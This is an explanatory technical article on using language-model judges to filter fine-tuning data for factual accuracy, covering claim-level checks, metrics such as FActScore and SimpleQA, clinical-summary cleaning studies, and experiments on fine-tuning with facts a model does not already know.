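# Filtering fine-tuning data for factual accuracy with a language model, and the effect on hallucination

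## How a language model labels and filters training examples

In factuality filtering, a labelling model marks training examples, or single statements in them, as factual or not before a language model is trained on them. The labelling model, often called a "judge", can be a language model or a smaller classifier. Developers then delete, rewrite or demote whatever it marked as false, hoping that the trained model will make fewer false statements. People can do the same checking, but it is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid annotators about four dollars per biography to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, and a training set may hold many thousands of answers.

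### From pretraining to preference tuning

Developers train a chat model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text and gains almost all of its knowledge of the world. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate the answers' tone, length, readiness to answer or decline, and errors. The dataset can be far smaller than the pretraining data. For example, *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used 3,468 examples from a crowd-sourced collection of conversations.

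In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reinforces good examples but has no direct means of making a fluent wrong answer less likely. Preference tuning instead trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from these pairs without a separate model that scores answers. It measures each change against a frozen copy of the starting model, which keeps the tuned model from drifting far.

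### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that is not supported by the text the model was given. Each kind requires a different check.

Factuality means agreement with the world, so a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia makes a factual error. Faithfulness means agreement with the source text in the prompt, whether or not that text is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a document states that the latest Summer Olympics, in 2024, took place on Mars. If the user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is factual but unfaithful.

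Some papers define hallucination more narrowly. Bang and colleagues count only output that conflicts with the prompt or the model's training data. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it therefore names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, they would call the answer out of date but not a hallucination. Becker and colleagues look only at claims that contradict real-world facts.

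### The general procedure

Becker and colleagues compare four filtering methods and describe them as variants of one algorithm. The methods differ in which prompts they process, whose answers they start from and which claims they flag.

A developer starts with a set of prompts. Some prompts, such as a request to shorten a paragraph, need no facts from memory, and some methods leave the answers to these as they are. For the other prompts, the developer either takes existing answers, often gold text (human-written text that the developer assumes is correct), or samples new ones from the model that will be trained.

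A language model then splits each answer into atomic claims, short statements of a single fact. Whole sentences are too coarse for labelling. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Becker and colleagues found that one widely used splitting prompt, designed for biographies, often produced claims such as "He has appeared in numerous films" when they ran it on general instruction data. Nobody can check such a claim without knowing who "he" is, so they switched to a prompt that asks for self-contained claims.

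Suppose a training example asks for a biography of Ada Morrow, an invented botanist, and the answer makes four claims: "Ada Morrow was a botanist. She was born in Dundee. She catalogued the mosses of Skye. She died in 1931." An encyclopedia article supports the first three claims but gives 1938 as the year of her death. The labelling model marks the last claim as false, and the developer has five options.

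| Option | What the training set then contains |
|---|---|
| Delete the claim | "Ada Morrow was a botanist. She was born in Dundee. She catalogued the mosses of Skye." |
| Drop the example | Nothing. The prompt goes too. |
| Rewrite the answer | "Ada Morrow, a botanist born in Dundee, catalogued the mosses of Skye." |
| Replace it with a refusal | "I'm sorry, I don't know much about Ada Morrow." |
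| Rank it below another answer | Both the original answer, marked as worse, and a second answer that gives 1938, marked as better. |

Deleting the false claim keeps the three true ones but can leave gaps and awkward prose, so many pipelines also rewrite what remains. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a study of long-form answers, removes unsupported claims and has a language model merge the rest into a passage. A rewriting model given the article could also correct the date to 1938. Dropping the whole example is simpler but discards the three true claims along with the false one. It suits short question-and-answer pairs, where a wrong answer leaves nothing worth keeping.

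Filtering methods tend to use refusals only as a last resort. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* inserts a refusal only when no claim about the subject remains. Becker and colleagues instruct their rewriting model to refuse when too few claims remain to answer the prompt, which turned 302 of 3,467 answers in one of their datasets into refusals. The biography of Ada Morrow still has three of its four claims, so it would probably be kept under either rule.

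Ranking, unlike filtering, keeps the worse answer in the data as a counterexample. It also requires only that one answer be better than the other, so an answer with three errors can be preferred over one with five. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sample several answers to each prompt, score them all, and pair any two whose scores differ, so ten answers yield up to 45 pairs.

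### What the labelling model checks against

"Factual" can mean at least five things in practice, depending on what the labelling model compares a claim with.

The natural standard for summaries and for answers about a document is whether the source supports them. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) reprints a prompt that applies this standard, taken from an open-source collection by ByteDance. Under the prompt, an answer passes if the context directly supports its facts, its dates and numbers are exact, and it admits uncertainty where information is incomplete. A short factual answer should also score higher than a longer one with unsupported claims. This check tests only faithfulness to the source, so an answer that repeats a false claim from the document can still pass.

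A language model can grade answers to short questions by comparing them with reference answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions that each have a single indisputable answer. Its grader, a prompted ChatGPT model, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, as in "I think it's either Malia and Sasha. Or it could be Malia and Jackie" for the names of Barack Obama's daughters. A plain "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Researchers still grade this way, and *Cortex* (2026) includes a version of the prompt that is a few lines long.

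Longer answers rarely have a reference answer, but their subjects often have an encyclopedia article. The labelling model then decides whether the article entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the article is. Becker and colleagues retrieve the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for a claim and ask a language model whether they entail it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* uses MiniCheck, a small classifier that returns a probability of support, and accepts a claim if that probability is above 50%. A true claim counts as unsupported if the article omits it, for example a claim about mosses when the article on Ada Morrow does not mention them.

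These three are external checks, because the label rests on a comparison with some text. An internal check draws on the model's own knowledge instead. The reason for wanting one is that a true statement can do harm in training if the model did not already know it. Internal checks come in several forms:

- Tian and colleagues turn each claim into a question ("In what year did Ada Morrow die?"), sample 20 answers from a model, and group the answers that mean the same. The share of the largest group is the claim's score. If 15 of the 20 answers say 1931, the score is 0.75.
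- Becker and colleagues have a stronger model write five differently worded questions about a claim, and sample two answers to each from the model that is to undergo training. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw an answer that entails it and no more than two draw one that contradicts it.
- *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's hidden states (the numbers the network computes while it processes a claim) whether the claim is true.

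The scoring rule of Tian and colleagues measures how consistently the model answers a question, not whether its most common answer matches the claim. Fifteen answers of "1938" would therefore also give the false claim about 1931 a score of 0.75. The procedure of Becker and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each answer with the claim. The probe is not a purely internal method, because its training labels come from the external check, although for a separate set of subjects.

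External and internal checks can disagree in both directions. If a model consistently gives 1931 as the year of Ada Morrow's death, an internal check will pass that claim even though it is false. The check will also reject a true claim about the mosses of Skye if the model never learned anything about them, even though the article supports the claim.

The fifth standard is a written rubric that the labelling model uses to score each example. *DKL* (2026) has a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and discards every pair that scores below 10. This reduced one set from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554. *DKL* filtered test questions, but the method could also be used on training data. Because the score also depends on qualities other than accuracy, the filter can discard a true but clumsily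 worded pair as easily as a false one.

### What one judge prompt asks for

Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label their training data and published the prompt. It instructs the model to act as an extremely strict judge of factuality and lists ten kinds of fault, including factual errors, fabricated details, invented names, contradictions, unverifiable statements, vague reasoning and missing critical facts. The model must label an answer 1, for hallucinated, if it has even one fault, and 0 only if it is fully factual and precise. It must return the label without an explanation.

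The prompt gives the judge the question and the answer but no reference text, so the label depends on GPT-4o-mini's internal knowledge. The judge assigns one label to the whole answer. Ada Morrow's biography gets a 1 because of one wrong year, but a biography with no false statements could also get a 1 for leaving out something important. "Hallucinated" in this data therefore includes answers that are only incomplete.

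The same paper evaluates the trained models with a much more lenient prompt. It tells the judge not to be a harsh critic and to score answers from 0 to 10, where 8 or 9 means mostly correct. The "hallucination rate" in the paper's results is the share of answers that score below 5. An answer with one wrong date would therefore count as hallucinated in the training data but very likely not in the evaluation.

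### How researchers measure the result

The commonest measure for long answers is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a reference supports. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced, averages it over a model's answers:

precision of one answer = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

FActScore of a model = average precision over the prompts that the model answers

Ada Morrow's biography scores 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the measure: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Because all claims count equally, a wrong year of death lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. They tested the measure on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this combination meets the assumptions reasonably well. They warn that the measure does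 not suit debatable or open-ended subjects.

The original FActScore excludes refusals. Becker and colleagues use a version that counts each refusal as fully supported, so their scores are not comparable with the original ones.

Precision is a proportion, but some studies use counts instead, such as errors per answer, the average number of false or unsupported claims in an answer. Tian and colleagues count correct and incorrect facts separately and call a result a strict improvement only when the model produces more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones. Amount of detail is the average number of claims in the answers the model gives. Abstention rate is the share of prompts on which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* counts a response as an abstention if its first sentence contains a first-person pronoun, a crude rule that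 its authors validated by hand.

Whether a model should decline to answer depends on the question. Bang and colleagues ask some questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, and declining is the right response to these. They also ask questions drawn from Wikipedia, which most models have presumably seen in training, and count declining to answer these as a false refusal.

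Short questions have one answer each, so researchers count the wrong answers and divide by either all questions or only those the model attempted. The choice can greatly change how models compare. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 60.8% of all questions wrongly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.1% (both are 2024 models). Most of this gap arose because Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of the questions unanswered, against 1% for GPT-4o. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-4o got about 61% wrong and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 56%.

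Wei and colleagues also combine the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones into an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. With *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* unanswered questions, it equals 2*c* ÷ (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*). They point out that a model can exploit this score by guessing whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Their alternative gives one point for a correct answer and zero for an abstention, and subtracts *p* points for a wrong answer. At *p* = 9, a model needs to get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero.

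### How saying less raises precision

A model can gain precision without learning anything. In a hypothetical example, three models have learned exactly the same facts, and a researcher asks each for biographies of ten people, five famous and five obscure. Model A writes 20 claims about each person. Model B stops after the first ten claims about each person. Model C writes 20 claims about each famous person and declines to write about the obscure ones.

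| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies written | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Claims per biography | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Supported claims in total | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Unsupported claims per biography | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Factual precision | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Models B and C score 20 points higher than model A, but their output contains a third fewer true claims. If refusals count as fully supported, model C's score rises to 90%.

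Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography are less accurate than early ones, and that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. A model can therefore raise its precision by cutting the end of its answers or declining obscure subjects. Precision also doesn't measure how much a model says. In the same study, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable precision, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

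Filtering makes the problem worse, because deletion shortens the training examples and refusals teach the model to decline. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* controls for length in the training data. For each subject, it finds the filtering condition that leaves the fewest supported claims and cuts the training examples in the other conditions to that number. Bang and colleagues correct the score instead. Their recall@K divides the number of supported claims by a fixed target *K*, which they set at 32, so a model cannot score well with just two safe sentences.

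Becker and colleagues asked two versions of the same small model for biographies of 500 people. One version had ordinary SFT, and the other was fine-tuned on answers from which every claim the model could not recall consistently had been removed.

| | Ordinary SFT | Unrecalled claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims in total | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported, refusals left out | 36.0% | 56.2% |
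| FActScore, refusals counted as fully supported | 34.1 | 76.4 |

The score rose by 42 points, but the share of supported claims in the biographies that the models actually wrote rose by 20 points. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative policy of answering. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had hallucinated, which benefits users who would rather have no biography than a false one. But the refusals also left the filtered model with an easier set of people to write about, so even the 20 points overstate how much more accurate it became on any one of them.

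## Patient summaries: deleting unsupported statements from the training examples

The simplest argument for filtering is that a model imitates its training examples, so cleaner examples should produce a more faithful model. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this on summaries that explain to hospital patients what happened during their stay. People cleaned the examples instead of a language model, so the test was free of the errors an automatic judge would introduce.

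### Doctors' summaries as training examples

The researchers started from 331,793 deidentified notes from a Boston hospital. Each training example paired two sections of a note. The input was the "brief hospital course", a record in clinical shorthand that averages about 550 words, and the target output was the discharge instructions, in which a doctor tells the patient the essentials in about 110 words.

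Doctors who write discharge instructions know more than the brief hospital course contains. They may have read other parts of the file or changed a prescription shortly before the patient left, so their instructions can include statements that the hospital course doesn't support. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that these statements are usually not medical errors. But a model given only the hospital course can learn from them to include details that its source does not give.

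Two sixth-year medical students, both working in a hospital, labelled 100 of the doctors' summaries. Nine of the protocol's eleven labels are for unsupported facts, with one each for conditions, procedures, medications, times, locations, numbers, names, words, and anything else. The other two are for statements that contradict the source and statements that contradict general medical knowledge, such as telling a patient who has just had a seizure that driving is fine. Annotators mark the smallest span that contains the error, so if a summary adds a dose to a drug that the source mentions without one, they mark only the dose. General advice, such as taking medication as prescribed, needs no support.

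The students found 286 hallucinations, almost three per summary. The researchers then made a cleaned copy of the 100 examples, replacing each hallucination with a useful fact from the source where there was one and deleting it otherwise. They kept every example, so the two training sets were the same size.

### What cleaning changed

The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on either the original or the cleaned examples. They also prompted GPT-4 with five original examples, five cleaned ones, or none. Each of the five set-ups summarised the same 20 hospital stays. The two students labelled the 100 summaries in shuffled order, without knowing which model had written each one.

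| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts | Jargon terms | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 165 |

Llama 2 hallucinated 40% less after training on cleaned examples. Its summaries stayed about as long and left out as many key facts as before, so the improvement did not come from saying less. They contained somewhat more jargon.

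Across the 20 summaries, unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medications from 9 to 1, which together account for 17 of the 21 hallucinations that disappeared. Unsupported words (11 before cleaning, 10 after) and contradictions of the source (3 and 4) barely changed. Cleaning seems to have made the model add fewer unsupported clinical details without making it more accurate about what the source does say.

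In one synthetic hospital course from the paper, a specialist suggests increasing a diabetic patient's metformin after discharge but names no dose. The model trained on original summaries generated an instruction to take 1000 mg twice a day, while the model trained on cleaned summaries generated an instruction to see a primary care doctor about diabetes medication. Both models also generated an incorrect instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

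GPT-4 produced a total of 14 hallucinations with original examples, 8 with cleaned examples and 9 with no examples, so cleaned examples were not clearly better than none. The experiment didn't test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on cleaned summaries is better than not fine-tuning.

The usual automatic scores would not have shown these differences. They measure how closely a summary matches the doctor's, so a model scores higher for reproducing the doctor's text, including any unsupported statements. An older, smaller model trained on tens of thousands of uncleaned examples scored highest, but the two annotators rated GPT-4 clearly higher on all five qualities they judged, including consistency with the source.

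### Automatic detection in the same study

Labelling the doctors' summaries took each student 36 hours, including time spent settling disagreements. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4, prompted with the protocol, could find the same hallucinations. With the best prompt, it found about 21% of those in the doctors' summaries, and only 20% of the passages it marked were hallucinations according to the students. In the model-written summaries it again found about 21%, and only 13% of the passages it marked were hallucinations. MedCat, a tool that recognises medical terms, did worse when the researchers used it to flag terms missing from the source.

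A GPT-4 filter with this accuracy would have left about four fifths of the hallucinations in the training data and damaged a good deal of supported text. This is partly because it is hard to agree on where a hallucination starts and ends. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the students' independent labels for the doctors' summaries scored 48 against each other, and GPT-4's labels scored 20 against the students' final labels.

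Newer models do better, at least on the easier task of judging whole summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached 84% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on clean texts) on this task. Deletion is harder because the judge has to locate the unsupported words. The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In tests on short hotel descriptions, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that some models consistently mark too many errors and others too few.

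### Deleting a sentence or the whole example

Simpler checks can handle far more data. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) cleaned several hundred thousand news summaries by checking only names, dates and numbers. They used a small language-processing model to list these entities in each article and its reference summary. If the summary contained an entity missing from the article, they deleted either the sentence containing it or the whole example. They then fine-tuned BART, a summarization model from 2019, and measured the share of its summaries with at least one unsupported entity. This narrow definition of hallucination doesn't count a correct name attached to the wrong action.

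They compared the cleaning with ordinary fine-tuning and with loss truncation. Loss truncation is an existing method that skips the training examples the model predicts least accurately, on the assumption that these are faulty.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, ordinary fine-tuning | 68.1% | 76.9% |
| Hallucination rate, loss truncation | 58.8% | 72.6% |
| Hallucination rate, sentences deleted | 32.0% | 70.0% |
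| Hallucination rate, whole examples deleted | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| Training examples before cleaning | 287,113 | 204,045 |
| Training examples after deleting sentences | 285,160 | 110,754 |
| Training examples after deleting whole examples | 187,465 | 110,745 |

The paper's headline reductions, 26.8% on CNN/DailyMail and 3.3% on XSum, are in percentage points and compare the better cleaning method with loss truncation. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the reductions are 36.1 and 7.6 points.

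The format of the summaries probably explains much of the gap between the datasets. A CNN/DailyMail summary is a set of highlights, so the example usually stays in the training set when one is deleted. An XSum summary is a single sentence, so deleting it removes the whole example. The two methods therefore left almost identical XSum training sets, each with little more than half of the original data. The starting model may also have contributed to the gap, because it was a version of BART already fine-tuned on the uncleaned XSum summaries.

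On CNN/DailyMail, deleting whole examples hardly lowered the rate, even though it also removed the unsupported entities that the check had found. One possible reason is that deleting sentences taught the model to write shorter summaries, which have fewer chances to include an unsupported name. The results don't include summary lengths, which would be needed to test this explanation.

Flores and Cohan also cleaned three datasets of simplified texts, with mixed results. In one, experts had summarised medical reviews in plain language and often added the date to which the evidence was current, although the source gave no date. Models trained on these summaries learned to add made-up dates. Deleting every affected example left only 245 of 3,568, but the hallucination rate still fell from 69.3% to 37.1%. In another dataset, which already had few unsupported entities, deleting examples raised the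 rate from 17.0% to 22.3%. The researchers had also tried GPT-4 as a detector, but it sometimes missed unsupported information, including the dates in the medical summaries.

### Language models as cleaners

More recent studies leave the labelling to models, and most of them use the flagged text instead of deleting it. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) uses the hospital notes again, with a newer and much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model writes a summary, a detector marks suspect passages, and the model revises them. Detection and revision repeat until the detector finds nothing more or they reach a fixed limit. The first draft and the revision then form a pair for preference tuning (DPO), with the revision as the preferred answer and no person checking the pair.

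Clinicians who did not know which model had written which summary counted the hallucinations on the annotated test set from the earlier study:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucinations | Relevance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no fine-tuning | 29 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuned on doctors' summaries | 57 | 3.03 |
| Preference tuning on revised summaries | 15 | 3.90 |

The first two rows show the comparison that was missing for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on uncleaned doctors' summaries almost doubled hallucinations, and unsupported procedures alone rose from 2 to 11. After preference tuning, the model produced roughly half as many hallucinations as the untuned model, and its higher relevance score suggests that it did not achieve this by leaving out important content. As with human cleaning, the improvement was all in unsupported facts, which fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. In two other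 small models, hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 in one and only from 15 to 13 in the other.

The best preference pairs came from MedCat, which had performed badly as a detector in the earlier study. The revision prompt may explain how a weak detector can still be useful. It includes instructions to keep any marked passage that the source supports, so a false alarm need not remove any content, and to add important facts that the draft left out. Seethakantha and colleagues did not run preference tuning on revisions made without a detector, so it is unclear how much the detector contributed to the final result. When they only revised summaries, with no training, the model produced 31 hallucinations without a detector and 25 with MedCat.

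Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. Four small models summarised news articles and chat dialogues, and GPT-4o marked every span inconsistent with the source. It marked at least one span in 47,678 of 111,897 summaries, so a filter that kept only clean summaries would discard 43% of the data. They compared a baseline model fine-tuned only on the clean summaries with methods that also learn from the rejected ones.

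One of these, unlikelihood training, treats clean summaries as ordinary examples. In a rejected summary it uses only the marked words, and adds a penalty for each:

penalty = −log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the marked word. The penalty is 2.3 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.1 at *p* = 0.1, so training penalizes most heavily the errors the model is most likely to make. On the dialogues, this raised the faithfulness score of Llama 3.1 8B from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5. Another method reached 4.76 by training one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on rejected ones, then subtracting part of what the second copy learned.

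GPT-4o also assigned these scores, so a model could have scored better simply by matching how GPT-4o labels errors. But AlignScore, a separate classifier, also showed gains, though smaller ones. Huang and colleagues did not train on the unfiltered summaries, so their results show how to use rejected text but not how much filtering itself helped.

A model can score its own sentences when its answers are based on documents. In *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write several candidates for each sentence of an answer. Each candidate's score is the average log-probability the model assigns to its words, given the question, the retrieved passages and the answer so far. Training then favours the higher-scoring candidate, and the improved model produces the data for the next round.

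After three rounds, the answers scored 73.9 out of 100 for faithfulness on AlignScore, compared with 65.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, and contained slightly more of the correct facts. Applying the same procedure to whole answers gave a score of only 64.5, which supports labelling in small units. But the ordinary fine-tuned model also reached 73.9 with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations open while the model writes. The best result, 84.9, came from combining the new training with a search guided by the model's own scores.

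*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares training with and without a filter in a customer-support system at Airbnb. Support staff supplied the training data by rating suggested replies and the help articles they drew on while serving customers. A language model then discarded examples that followed the prompt poorly or in which a rating conflicted with what the employee had told the customer. It removed 14.3% of the examples for the models that find and rank articles, and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

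| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant articles found among the top 75 | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Overlap between articles cited by the model and by staff | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| Correctness of replies | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Removing a third of the training examples did not change the writing model's accuracy. The filter mainly detected inconsistent labels and only indirectly detected false statements, which may be why the improvements were in retrieval and citation. The researchers switched the filter on or off for all the models together, so the better citations may even be a by-product of better retrieval.

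### How much 20 hospital stays can show

The Llama 2 result comes from 20 summaries per condition, and the number of hallucinations varied greatly between summaries, with a standard deviation of 2.39 for original examples and 1.99 for cleaned ones. Summaries had 1.05 fewer hallucinations on average with cleaned examples, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated as if the two sets were independent samples, runs from a reduction of 2.5 to an increase of 0.4. The interval for GPT-4 also includes zero. Both sets cover the same hospital stays, so comparing them stay by stay would probably be more precise, but that requires the individual counts.

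Larger differences are detectable in a sample of this size. With the same original examples, GPT-4 made 1.9 fewer hallucinations per summary than Llama 2, and the interval for that difference is about 0.8 to 3.1.

These intervals reflect only the variation between summaries. They don't account for differences between training runs, which could be considerable with only 100 examples, or for the annotators' judgement. Only 59% of the hallucinations that the two students finally agreed on in the model-written summaries had been found by both of them independently. Stricter annotators might have reported higher totals, although shuffling the summaries made it less likely that the students favoured one condition.

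An independent comparison would need about 70 summaries per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction as large as the one measured for Llama 2. At the students' pace, labelling those 140 summaries would take each annotator about 34 hours.

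## Known and unknown facts: the controlled question-answering experiments

The doctors' discharge instructions did harm because they contained details that the model could not find in its source. A similar problem arises when the prompt is a question with no source. Suppose a training example gives the correct birthplace of an obscure composer. If the model never learned the birthplace in pretraining, fine-tuning pushes it to produce an answer that nothing it knows supports. An external check would pass this example because the answer is true.

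Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know makes it hallucinate more. Most later work on the question builds on their experiment. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question correctly before fine-tuning.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

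The researchers used short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, and developed a sorting method called SliCK to find out which answers it had already learned.

SliCK puts each question to the model in ten different prompts. Each prompt opens with four solved questions of the same kind to show the model the format. For every prompt, the researchers collect one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and 16 sampled answers, in which the choice of each word is partly random. This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

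| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

One of the questions is "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The district is in Belize, and the answer is Punta Gorda. PaLM 2-S gave Punta Gorda as its greedy answer to some prompts and Belmopan, the national capital, to others, so the question is MaybeKnown. If all ten greedy answers had been Punta Gorda, it would have been HighlyKnown. If all ten had been wrong but Punta Gorda had appeared just once among the 160 sampled answers, it would have been WeaklyKnown. A question is Unknown only if all 170 answers are wrong.

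Exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, so the researchers read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong. Later results also supported the Unknown category, because even after fine-tuning, no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

### What happened as the model learned unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions shared no names or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

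A higher share of Unknown examples lowered test accuracy, but mainly once the model had trained long enough to learn them. The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference. After all 50 epochs, the model had learned everything in the training set, and models trained with Unknown examples were clearly less accurate than models trained on the same sets without them.

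A simple equation fitted to all the runs describes the relationship:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the number of Known examples the model has learned, as a fraction of the whole training set, and *U* is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers predicted accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy of a model trained on such a set fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy.

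Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For instance, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The fitted drop was smaller for these questions, 3.0 compared with 8.3 for the kinds in the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on each category separately.

| Training examples | Accuracy, early stop | Accuracy, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
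|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

After 50 epochs on Unknown examples, the model failed on 44% of the questions that it had answered correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave higher accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones, almost entirely because the model improved on questions that it had previously answered correctly only some of the time. A filter that keeps only HighlyKnown examples would remove these useful MaybeKnown examples.

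The researchers also tried replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". When half the examples were Unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and it no longer fell with more training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% when it answered everything.

### The same experiment in newer models

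All of these results came from one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with three open-weight models, mostly using the smallest, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, leaving out the two categories in between. They tested it on other HighlyKnown facts of the same four kinds: the country a place is in, capitals, the language of a work, and the country a work comes from.

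Within one or two epochs, the model had learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78.0%. When the researchers trained it on the 8,000 known facts alone, it ended at 95.8%, with no such fall. Both runs used the same known facts, so the difference must come from the unknown ones. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85–86% with unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

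Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on held-out MaybeKnown questions. The pattern reversed for WeaklyKnown questions, where accuracy started at only 15–17% and stayed at about 14% when the training set included unknown facts, but fell to 4–5% after training on known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may make faintly stored ones harder to retrieve. This result and the MaybeKnown result of Gekhman and colleagues are reasons not to set a familiarity filter too strictly.

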